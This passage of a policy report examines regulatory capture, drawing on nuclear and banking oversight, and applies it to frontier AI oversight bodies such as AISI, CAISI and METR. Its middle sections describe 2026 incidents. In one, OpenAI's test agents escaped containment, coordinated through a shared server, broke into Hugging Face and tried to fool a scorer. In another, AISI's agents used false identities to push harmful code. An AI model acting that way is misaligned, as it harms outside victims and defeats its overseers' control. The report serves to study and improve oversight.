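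A METI official who joined NISA could expect to return to another part of the ministry after a few years, and so had a reason not to annoy future colleagues there. Under the new rule, joining the authority meant giving up part of a ministry career. This should attract people who want to be regulators, but it also reduces the number of experienced officials willing to come.

It is difficult to tell how much the rule affected recruitment, because the authority was absorbing JNES and writing new standards at the same time. In 2016 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency urged the authority to improve its inspectors' skills, Claims Journal (2016) reported. The authority promised to hire more people and train them better, and planned to send five inspectors to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for training, according to Insurance Journal (2016). By 2025 it had 1,064 employees.

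Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority borrows staff from the companies it regulates. CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, used government data in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) to show that the number of private-sector secondees had risen significantly since 2012, though they remained a small share of the workforce. It found people from regulated companies and their subcontractors in the licensing departments and regional offices as well as in research. Secondees cannot work on matters involving the company that sent them or hold posts that could approve its applications.

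CNIC did not allege that any secondee had favoured an employer. But the Japanese regulator's rules bar officials who came from METI from going back to promoting nuclear power, while engineers on loan from regulated companies are expected to return to those companies. AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are not known to have tried such loans with frontier developers.

Kurokawa and Ninomiya dismissed the reform as "cosmetic" in 2018, complaining that the authority lacked independence and transparency and that parliament had mostly lost interest in monitoring it. Kurokawa had chaired the commission and was judging a government that had not carried out all his recommendations. Some of their criticism is now out of date. They cited the 2016 review, whose leader had found that inspectors could not move freely around a plant or respond quickly to problems. The authority brought in a new inspection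 system in 2020, modelled on the American one. *原子力規制事務所における検査活動について* (嶋﨑, 2022), a talk by the head of the authority's office at the Takahama plant, describes inspectors with free access to any facility, activity or information they want to check.

In November 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart under the new rules, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath Unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant. Its predecessor, NISA, might well have left the operator to decide what to do about the possible fault.

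### Jeffrey Merrifield's job search

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no role in promoting nuclear power, but one of its commissioners, Jeffrey Merrifield, negotiated for a job in the industry while voting on matters that affected it. Twelve days after his term ended in 2007, he became a vice-president at the Shaw Group, which built and serviced nuclear plants, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog organisation.

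Merrifield hired a lawyer in 2006 to look for jobs for him. In a letter asking the NRC to investigate, POGO (2007) reported that he had told Bloomberg there was a "Chinese wall" between them. In principle, a commissioner can't favour the companies his lawyer has approached if he doesn't know which they are.

The NRC's inspector general found that the wall did not last. *IG Found Former NRC Commissioner Merrifield Violated Ethics Laws* describes hundreds of pages that POGO obtained from the inquiry. Months before he left the NRC, Merrifield began calling and visiting potential employers himself. At an NRC conference in 2007, he asked the head of an NRC-licensed company why the company had not offered him a job. He also asked the chief executive of Exelon, the largest nuclear utility, to recommend him to Shaw and General Electric. The chief executive did so, and Merrifield later asked him what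 pay to request.

In the two months before he accepted Shaw's offer, Merrifield cast two votes affecting the companies he was talking to. One approved China's purchase of AP1000 reactors, a deal in which Shaw had a financial interest. The other changed the criteria for emergency cooling systems in a way that would benefit Westinghouse, of which Shaw owned 20%. The inspector general found that he had ignored advice from the NRC's top lawyer and had taken part in 27 final decisions that could have benefited nuclear companies or their contractors.

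Merrifield recused himself from some matters, but he told his staff about the recusals orally and never gave them a list of companies. One staff member told investigators that Merrifield wanted to keep his job search out of documents the public could request. Without a written list, his staff could not warn him when a matter involving a company he was negotiating with came up for a vote.

The inspector general referred the case to the Justice Department, but federal prosecutors in Maryland declined to bring charges. The inquiry found that the votes "could have potentially" benefited the companies, but did not establish that Merrifield's job search changed how he voted. The evidence that it did is weak, since a commissioner with no plans to leave might have approved both measures. The episode is, however, good evidence that recusal can fail when it is left to the official alone.

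A later inquiry found a conflict of interest among the NRC's part-time advisers. The NRC had asked a committee on the medical uses of radioactive material whether hospitals should have to report certain leaks of radioactive drugs into patients' tissue, so the committee was helping to decide which incidents regulators would hear about. Two of its 13 members held leadership posts in an outside organisation that opposed the petition for a reporting rule, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC OIG Releases Report on Appearance of Conflict of Interest*. Axios' *Conflicts found on nuclear medicine safety panel* (2024) reported that the NRC had no policy requiring it to check advisers for conflicts.

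### Rotating resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, normally at least two. They work there every day and can watch operators in the control room, read maintenance records and see how managers react when something breaks. An inspector who visits once a year sees much less, and the plant has time to prepare for the visit.

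Inspectors who spend years at one plant tend to become friends with its staff, and they may start to see a persistent fault as normal there. The NRC has therefore limited inspectors to seven years at one site. When an inspector moves, the site loses an inspector who knows its history, and the inspector's family has to move too. Seven years still gives an inspector time to learn a complicated plant.

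Rotating inspectors breaks their ties to a plant more effectively than their ties to the industry. A large utility may also own an inspector's next plant, and an inspector who wants a job in the industry can impress managers at any plant. Rotation also does not apply to commissioners such as Merrifield, who are not assigned to plants.

Japan has adopted much of the same approach. Its Nuclear Regulation Authority had 70 resident inspectors in 22 regional offices in September 2024, or about three per office (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2025). In 2011 its predecessor, NISA, inspected plants every 13 months and checked safety measures quarterly, with no surprise inspections.

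### How far the comparison applies to AI

Frontier AI has fewer companies than Japan had power suppliers, and oversight bodies depend on those companies at least as heavily as NISA depended on the suppliers. If a developer told AISI that a dangerous behaviour was too rare to matter, staff who could not check the claim would be in much the same position as NISA when it accepted the tsunami estimates. Japan's experience supports hiring some people who can find the flaws in a company's argument, and suggests giving them a direct part in the decision, which JNES's engineers lacked.

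Some AI bodies have a form of METI's double role. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act and has units that encourage the use of AI. A ban on hiring from OpenAI would not change either arrangement.

Separating a regulator from the industry's promoters does not permanently protect its independence. Experts at a private meeting in February 2026 discussed how developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) reports one suggestion that industry organisations could publicly support a strong regulator, because losing public confidence in it might erode support for nuclear power. AI developers have a similar reason to want credible testing, though a developer can still gain from a lenient report on its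 own model.

An NRC inspector has the legal power to walk into a control room, while AISI and CAISI see only what developers agree to show them. In Japan, the danger was that nuclear officials would not use their powers. An AISI tester has fewer powers to neglect, but more reason to avoid upsetting a developer, because access depends on the developer's agreement. The EU AI Office is closer to a nuclear regulator because it has powers of compulsion, but it does not have inspectors permanently stationed at developers.

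Resident inspectors could still be useful at a frontier developer if the law gave them access. They would see how staff respond to a failed safety test before anyone writes a report. But the NRC's seven-year limit would be far too long, since it is more than twice as long as AISI has existed. Rotation would also be harder, because an inspector moving from OpenAI to Anthropic would know a competitor's secrets, and after four or five moves there would be no new developers to send her to.

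AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Construction of Fukushima Daiichi began in 1967, and the plant was still running in 2011, so an engineer who had left the industry ten years earlier could still understand most of it. That makes permanent regulatory careers, and a rule against going back, easier to sustain than in AI. TEPCO postponed the seismic check for years, so NISA had plenty of time to object, but an AI developer can release a model and replace it within months, so a warning that arrives a few weeks late may have little effect.

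Nuclear regulators also have established standards to measure themselves against. The Fukushima commission could compare Japan's rules with foreign requirements for blackouts, and it cited a US security order issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that might have prevented the accident if NISA had passed it on to TEPCO. AI has no comparable standards. If an AISI report called a weakness moderate, an investigator would have to decide what a reasonable tester should have called it before asking whether anyone had softened the finding.

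## How shared background affects judgment about incidents

Officials can treat a company leniently without hoping for anything in return. Someone who trained at a frontier developer may see an event the way its staff do. The resulting leniency is harder to detect than a favour because the official sincerely believes it is justified. Serious AI incidents are too few and too different from one another for the kind of comparison made in the patent and credit-rating studies, which covered thousands of similar decisions. The evidence on shared outlook comes mostly from inside accounts of one bank regulator and from the records of two AI incidents in July 2026.

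### Cultural capture

James Kwak, an American law professor, set out the idea of cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) to explain why US regulators who took no bribes still came to share the banks' view that financial innovation needed little restraint. He argued that regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people whose status they look up to, and people they know. An AISI tester who thinks of herself as a machine-learning researcher may identify more with researchers at OpenAI than with civil servants in her own department. She may also admire the people who built the model she is testing, and some of them may be her friends.

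Kwak thought these influences matter most when a question is complicated and the evidence is inconclusive, because officials then rely on people they trust. The first hours of an AI incident are often like this. The logs are long, nobody has read most of them, and the people who can explain them fastest work for the company.

Kwak acknowledged, as Ikeda did about Japan, that officials' agreement with a company does not prove capture. Showing cultural capture would take evidence, which is rare, that officials judged the same facts differently because of who presented them, or that they held back a criticism they believed was right.

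### The Beim report and Carmen Segarra's recordings

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, to find out why its examiners had failed to head off the financial crisis. Beim and a small team interviewed about two dozen people, most of them Fed staff. He reported that supervisors had deferred too much to banks and been less aggressive in finding and following up problems. One manager said that within three weeks on the job he had seen regulatory capture set in. Beim also reported that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that layers of internal review diluted findings until everyone could agree on them.

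Dudley had not meant the report for the public, but the commission that investigated the financial crisis released it in 2011. The report carries weight because Fed staff were criticising their own institution. But they were speaking just after the crisis, when earlier deference looked worse than it had at the time. Beim also did not compare examiners who had worked at banks with those who had not.

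Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. In October 2011 the Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in compliance at several banks, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors thought Goldman did have a policy, whatever its faults, and pressed her to change her finding. She refused, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

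Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, supervisors discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that the Fed's senior official at Goldman had called "legal but shady". They planned to challenge Goldman about the deal, but raised it only mildly when they met. Afterwards one of them suggested telling Goldman not to take their questions as criticism, so that it would keep volunteering information.

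The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. It was entitled to overrule a new examiner whose evidence it found weak. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 because the Fed guidance she relied on did not give her whistleblower protection, so no court decided whether her bosses had been too soft. The dispute over Goldman's policy could have been an honest disagreement, but the Santander recording is better evidence of capture because the supervisors themselves thought the deal was questionable and still worried about offending the bank.

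Segarra, the dissenter, had come from the banks, while the official who pressed her hardest had spent most of his career at the Fed. So people who have never worked in an industry can still become deferential to a company in it if they deal with the company daily and depend on it for information. This may apply to some of AISI's testers.

### Noticing the Hugging Face break-in

Officials handling an incident have to decide whether something unusual has happened, how serious it is, what caused it, whom to tell and what to publish. Of all AI incidents, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has the fullest public record of these decisions, although OpenAI rather than officials made most of them.

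The break-in began with a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company had switched off some safeguards and confined the AI agents to closed environments. According to OpenAI, agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July, used login details that other people had left exposed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

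OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before then. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were leaving one another messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

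OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, and disclosed its own role on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

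Such events may have seemed ordinary inside the company. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's booster seals on flight after flight, and each safe landing made the damage easier to accept.

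Nobody who made these decisions at OpenAI worked for an oversight body, so the decisions are evidence of the habits a former employee might bring to one. Someone who left OpenAI in June 2026 would have known that agents could leave one another messages through a software server. Few outsiders would have thought to look for that, but the former employee might also have thought it routine.

### Grading its severity

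OpenAI's safety framework has a cyber capability threshold that requires a model to find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), one expert doubted that the flaws used in the break-in were severe enough to qualify. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought that a model that outsmarted its creators, escaped and attacked another company had surely crossed some line.

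A former OpenAI employee might know what "all severity levels" was meant to cover in the company's threshold, and whether OpenAI had applied it strictly in the past. That would help an official catch OpenAI bending its own rule. But an official who asks only whether the incident crossed OpenAI's threshold is judging the incident by OpenAI's standard, and the damage to Hugging Face was the same however the company read that threshold. Someone who had worked with the threshold for years would probably find it harder to set aside than a newcomer.

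### METR's investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to analyse how its agents had behaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

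OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, and by the end of it had supplied about 285 agent logs of its own choosing. To find out how much was missing, the investigators searched the logs for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the logs covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 logs chosen by a simple search. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the main week. Without the check, the team might have based its account of the incident on logs that left out most of the relevant activity.

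The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They did not have time to read the logs themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. They found that its readings often reflected the point of view of the agent whose log it was given. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive.

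The agreement limited the team to seven questions and mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions, which was whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and the investigators agreed that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had responded.

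The scope therefore let the team blame the benchmark but not OpenAI's training or its staff's decisions. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which could have explained why the agents took instructions from one another, but the team could not follow this up. A former employee on an official inquiry might have known about that training from the start and insisted on including it in the scope, although she might have been reluctant to blame her old team's work.

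### METR's ties to OpenAI and where the accounts differed

Nothing public suggests that any of the three investigators had worked at OpenAI, but people close to METR had. Barnes, who heads METR, is a former OpenAI employee and once held shares in the company. She has written that she pledged in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity and would have sold it sooner if the company had offered more opportunities to do so. METR's page *Paul Christiano* says that he is a former adviser and board member who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that Tom Cunningham, now a METR researcher, had left OpenAI in a dispute over its reluctance to publish negative findings. His history with OpenAI could make him harder on the company than an outsider would be.

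METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in this investigation. METR also depends on the companies' cooperation for its other work, and that dependence seems to have mattered more than anyone's former job. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

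OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It commented on the drafts three times, and the investigators made changes of emphasis and tone as well as corrections. A commenter on the copy posted to LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The criticism of the terms is fair, but it does not show that the findings are wrong. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

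They disagreed with OpenAI mainly about motive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first described agents breaking in to steal the benchmark's solutions. The company's later technical report also stressed that agents expected to find material relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. This finding is arguably less comfortable for OpenAI because it means agents were working out how to hide their cheating, although the investigators rarely found them trying to deceive people.

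OpenAI's report was harsher than METR's about OpenAI's own staff. Only OpenAI's report includes the 27 June advice not to stop the test, because METR's investigators had no mandate to examine such decisions. Counting criticisms of OpenAI is therefore a misleading way to judge METR's independence.

### AISI as judge of its own test

Less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI had its own incident. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its hacking tests took unsanctioned actions on the internet directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into public software, but the volunteer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm.

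On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the tests within an hour. OpenAI responded much more slowly, though it was running tens of thousands of agents and AISI only 122 tests. But AISI's agents had already been misbehaving for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

How serious AISI's results look depends on how they are grouped. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8%). Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). AISI published all these counts but led with the 10 out of 122. An official could accurately stress the 8% to protect Anthropic or the 21% because of a grudge. There is no sign that AISI chose its lead figure for such a reason.

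AISI had an interest in how the cause was assigned, because it could blame the models or its own procedures, and it blamed both. It had deliberately allowed internet access, the developers' hacking filters were off, and in several runs a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also pointed out that some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so its mistake did not fully explain the misbehavior.

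AISI's account is fairly candid for an organisation investigating itself, but parts of it read like a defence. AISI called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and described its settings as common practice in the field. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote more bluntly that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" during a test. Common practice is a weak excuse when a few companies and evaluators, who hire from one another, set the practice. The settings may have been reasonable by the standards of early 2026, but an official from aviation or nuclear safety would probably have asked why agents trained to hack had open internet access at all.

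AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently. METR has no stake in AISI's test, but it would be judging an organisation that it lists as both a funder and a partner. A reviewer with no links to either body would be hard to find, because few organisations can read thousands of pages of agent logs.

### Whom to tell and what to publish

OpenAI told the maker of its server software about a flaw on 6 July, the day after finding the compromise, but Hugging Face did not hear from OpenAI until 20 July. That makes sense if the staff thought in early July that they had a software bug, since engineers routinely report bugs to the supplier. In that case, their judgment of the incident's severity in effect determined whom they told.

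British officials also had no clear rule to follow. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the government which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. When no rule specifies who must be told and how soon, whoever first hears about an incident decides, and that person's personal contacts matter more.

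An official who used to work for the developer can call the right engineer and learn in an hour what might take a week to get by formal letter. She knows who can stop a test. But calling a friend can also give the company time to prepare its explanation before ministers or the victims hear of the incident. If she trusts the engineer, she may decide after the call that nobody else needs to know. AISI, by contrast, notified GitHub, the platform on which its agents had acted, before publishing its statement in early August, about a week after the alert.

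Publishing a report raises the question of what the company may keep secret. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased others. A former employee could tell an oversight body which claims to secrecy were genuine, but she may also accept them too readily after years in a company where publishing less was the safe choice.

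OpenAI left some events out of its early disclosures. Blumenthal cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that the company had known about the messages by June, and Blumenthal asked why it had not disclosed them. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's staff noticed the messages and decided to block the site without telling the public. They may have had a good security reason for not telling the public, but people who saw such messages as routine would have had little reason to announce them.

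Investigators who publish their findings must also decide how alarmed to sound. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators called the break-in a major warning shot, and possibly the last, but stressed that this was a personal opinion. The joint report is more restrained. Officials at AISI or CAISI generally cannot publish their own views alongside the official one, so a disagreement about tone within a government team would usually stay internal.

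### A severity decision with and without a former employee

Suppose an oversight body learns that a developer's agent has left its test environment and used somebody else's password. Nobody has found any damage, but a panel must decide that day whether to alert ministers and warn other possible victims. The incident is serious if the agent is likely to do the same elsewhere, and minor if it resulted from a one-off mistake in the set-up.

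The panel judges that missing a serious incident is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. It should then raise the alert if

chance that the incident is serious > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%.

A panel of career officials who have never seen such an escape might guess that the chance is 40% and raise the alert. Raising the alert protects the public if the incident is serious, but if the panel does it for every escape, ministers will soon stop listening.

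Suppose the panel gains a member who used to run tests at the company. She remembers 20 similar escapes, only one of them serious, so she puts the chance at 5%. If the others defer to her experience, the panel does not raise the alert. Her figure may be better than a guess, but it comes from older models and from a company that may not have investigated every escape. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If today's models make a serious incident four times as likely relative to a minor one, the odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%, and the panel should raise the alert.

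Unlike her colleagues, she knows that the company's tests share one software server, so she asks for its logs and finds the same trick in an unrelated test. If that discovery is ten times as likely when an incident is serious as when it isn't, the odds that this one is serious rise to 40 to 19, a probability of about 68%.

Loyalty could also affect her decision by making a false alarm seem worse to her. If she pictures former teammates losing their weekend and a product launch slipping, she might treat a miss as only three times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold would then be 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%.

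| Basis for the estimate | Chance that it is serious | Alert at a 10% threshold? | Alert at a 25% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career officials' guess | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Her memory of 20 escapes | 5% | No | No |
| The same, adjusted for newer models | 17% | Yes | No |
| The same, plus the server logs | 68% | Yes | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a shared sense of what is normal lowers her estimate, while loyalty raises her threshold. New evidence can correct her estimate but not her threshold, because how bad a false alarm is depends on values, not on anything in the logs. The panel should therefore use her memory and her questions about the server, but set the threshold without her. It should also write down everyone's estimate before she speaks, because hearing her 5% could lead the others to lower theirs before anyone asks for the logs, much as internal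 review at the New York Fed weakened findings until there was a consensus.

### The record that would show an effect

No public evidence shows that an investigator's past or present ties to a developer changed a finding about an AI incident. METR's disclosure comes closest, but it concerns an organisation's need for access, not anyone's former job. The blinders Irving admits to in *Reflections on AISI* concern research priorities. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because oversight bodies publish almost nothing that could reveal such an effect, and CAISI has stopped publishing its model reports.

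Drafts would be the most useful record. Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI six versions of their report between 1 and 21 August and published the dates but not the texts. Comparing the versions, along with a record of who requested each change, would show whether a finding became milder and whether new evidence justified it. A changed conclusion alone would prove little, because the team received far more logs in mid-August and this new evidence changed the report considerably.

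An oversight body would also need each investigator to declare former employers with dates, shareholdings, close friends or relatives at the company and any current job applications. An organisation-wide statement, like METR's on payment and credits, cannot show whether the person who graded an incident used to work with the person who caused it. The file should record each member's first severity grade, any written dissent and when the body told each outside party.

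With grades from enough incidents, an oversight body could distinguish loyalty to a former employer from a shared idea of what is normal. If former OpenAI staff grade OpenAI's incidents one point lower than their colleagues do on a five-point scale, but give Anthropic's incidents the same grades as their colleagues, that would suggest loyalty to OpenAI. If they grade every company's incidents one point lower, they probably either brought a more relaxed standard from industry or understand the incidents better than their colleagues do. The relaxed standard would be more likely if incidents they had called minor later turned out to be serious.

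Much of this record would have to stay confidential, because it would contain company secrets and staff would be less frank if they expected their first guesses to be published. But someone outside the body needs the power to demand the record, as the Fukushima commission had.

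## What leaves with departing staff

When a staff member resigns from an oversight body, her severity grades and written dissents stay in its files. She takes with her her skills, her friendships with former colleagues and her memory of confidential tests, possibly to a company she used to test.

### The departures on record

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, made the most prominent known move from an AI oversight body to a frontier developer. She left the institute in February 2025, about a year after her appointment. In that year the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal. Concordia's profile *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments.

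In the UK, senior officials need their department's approval for many outside jobs, and the department publishes its decisions. The DSIT list for 2025 includes two moves to Anthropic. The list for January to March 2026 names four people, none of whom went to a frontier developer (DSIT, 2026). Former AISI staff have also gone to nonprofits. Peter Wallich now runs research programmes at the Constellation Institute, a US AI safety nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

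| Person | Public role | Left | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | February 2025 | Anthropic, head of beneficial deployments |
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director for AI international policy, DSIT | 28 February 2025 | Anthropic, external affairs |
| Charlie Ogilvie | Deputy director for strategy, DSIT | May 2025 | Universities UK, deputy director of policy |
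| Imran Shafi | Director for AI opportunities and policy, DSIT | 1 June 2025 | Nscale, chief strategy officer (title unconfirmed) |
| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering, DSIT | 1 December 2025 | Anthropic, member of technical staff |
| Liam Wilkinson | Head of AI incubation, DSIT | 31 March 2026 | Tony Blair Institute, principal applied AI engineer |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | 2026 | Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded |
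| Chris Fall | Director, CAISI | July 2026 | Not reported |
| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser, AISI | Not reported | Constellation Institute |

Lowe started at Anthropic the day after he left government, and McGregor 18 days after. Nscale builds AI data centres and does not train frontier models. Universities UK represents universities, so Ogilvie's move was not to an academic post. The table leaves out Matt Clifford, who took a role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, because ARIA funds research and does not oversee developers.

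None of the DSIT job titles indicates that its holder worked in AISI. The public record therefore shows one policy official and one engineer from AISI's parent department joining Anthropic, but no AISI tester joining a company whose models they had tested.

### What the lists leave out

Such a tester would probably not appear in the lists, which DSIT says cover only the two lowest grades of the senior civil service, their equivalents and special advisers of similar rank. Most of AISI's researchers are likely to be below that level, so one could leave for OpenAI without any official publishing the move.

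The DSIT lists also leave out the most senior officials, whose cases the Civil Service Commission handles and publishes separately. For example, its *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026) concerns the government's former chief digital officer, who had worked at DSIT among other departments and wanted a paid, part-time role with an AI trade body.

Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as head of AISI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Ilott is in neither DSIT release, but that may only mean that he stayed in government, since the rules concern outside jobs. The series of releases will be harder to follow because, as Computer Weekly reported, the government disbanded DSIT in July 2026 and is setting up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

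Two of the ten departing officials in the DSIT entries joined a frontier developer, but these figures cannot be used to calculate a departure rate for AISI or its technical staff. The ten come from the whole department and include a communications director who went to work for English cricket. The lists also do not give the number of officials who worked on AI and stayed.

The largest US count comes from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in government. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials who had joined the AI industry. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, with 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The company figures are useful as minimums. But the group searched for people who had gone to AI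 firms, so its figures don't show what share of officials did. It also counted officials from the whole executive branch and defined the industry to include chip makers, consultancies and investors. Many of these people were political appointees whose jobs would have ended with the administration anyway.

### Capacity

When a tester leaves, her employer loses her work until a replacement has learned the job. The share of staff still learning at any time is roughly

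time needed to learn the job ÷ average length of stay.

If a new tester takes six months to become fully useful and the average stay is two years, a quarter of the team is still learning. If the average stay is six years, the share falls to about 8%. On a technical staff of 100, that is a difference of about 17 people. The six-month figure is an assumption. The loss is the same whether a tester leaves for a university or for Google DeepMind.

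Much of the disruption at the US centre was unrelated to company job offers. In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the centre's parent agency, according to Lawfare. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the centre's staff were still on probation because it was so new. In April 2026 one director lasted only days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). ABC News reported that the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

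In October the White House planned to take three of the centre's senior officials as well. Reuters, citing The Information, said they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Moving them could give the centre's work more weight in the White House, but it would leave a very small organisation with fewer experienced people. Although OpenAI had recruited staff from the centre, it had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

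Reorganisation also takes time. When peers questioned the government about DSIT's abolition, the crossbencher Lionel Tarassenko said that setting up a new department would take 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models".

### Contacts

A former official knows who drafts the advice to ministers, which adviser is sceptical and whom to call when a decision is close. Emery and Faccio's findings on government contracts suggest that this knowledge can be worth money to an employer.

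McGregor's case shows how directly contacts can carry over. She had led on international AI policy, and her new job was in external affairs. The conditions on her move restricted lobbying, but she could still work on the government's recent agreement with Anthropic. The government may have gained from that, because an agreement works better when somebody on the other side understands how Whitehall operates. As far as the published lists show, Anthropic's competitors had nobody from the same team.

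Departing staff's contacts become less useful as their old colleagues change jobs, unless people keep moving in both directions. Wilkinson joined the Tony Blair Institute, which had hired a senior DSIT official and lent them back to their old post, as openDemocracy revealed. An institute that both hires officials and lends them back always has someone who knows the current staff.

### Confidential knowledge

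Developers already learn a good deal about their own models from the AI Security Institute (AISI), as its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes. A former AISI employee who told Anthropic how AISI had broken an Anthropic model would often be repeating what the company had already heard from AISI.

The more sensitive knowledge concerns AISI's future tests and other companies' models. AISI's testers know which private tasks they will use next, what score would worry them and which kinds of attack they haven't tried yet. They may also know what a competitor's next model can do and which of its safeguards failed. The US institute was in the same position from 2024, when agreements gave it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration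 with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

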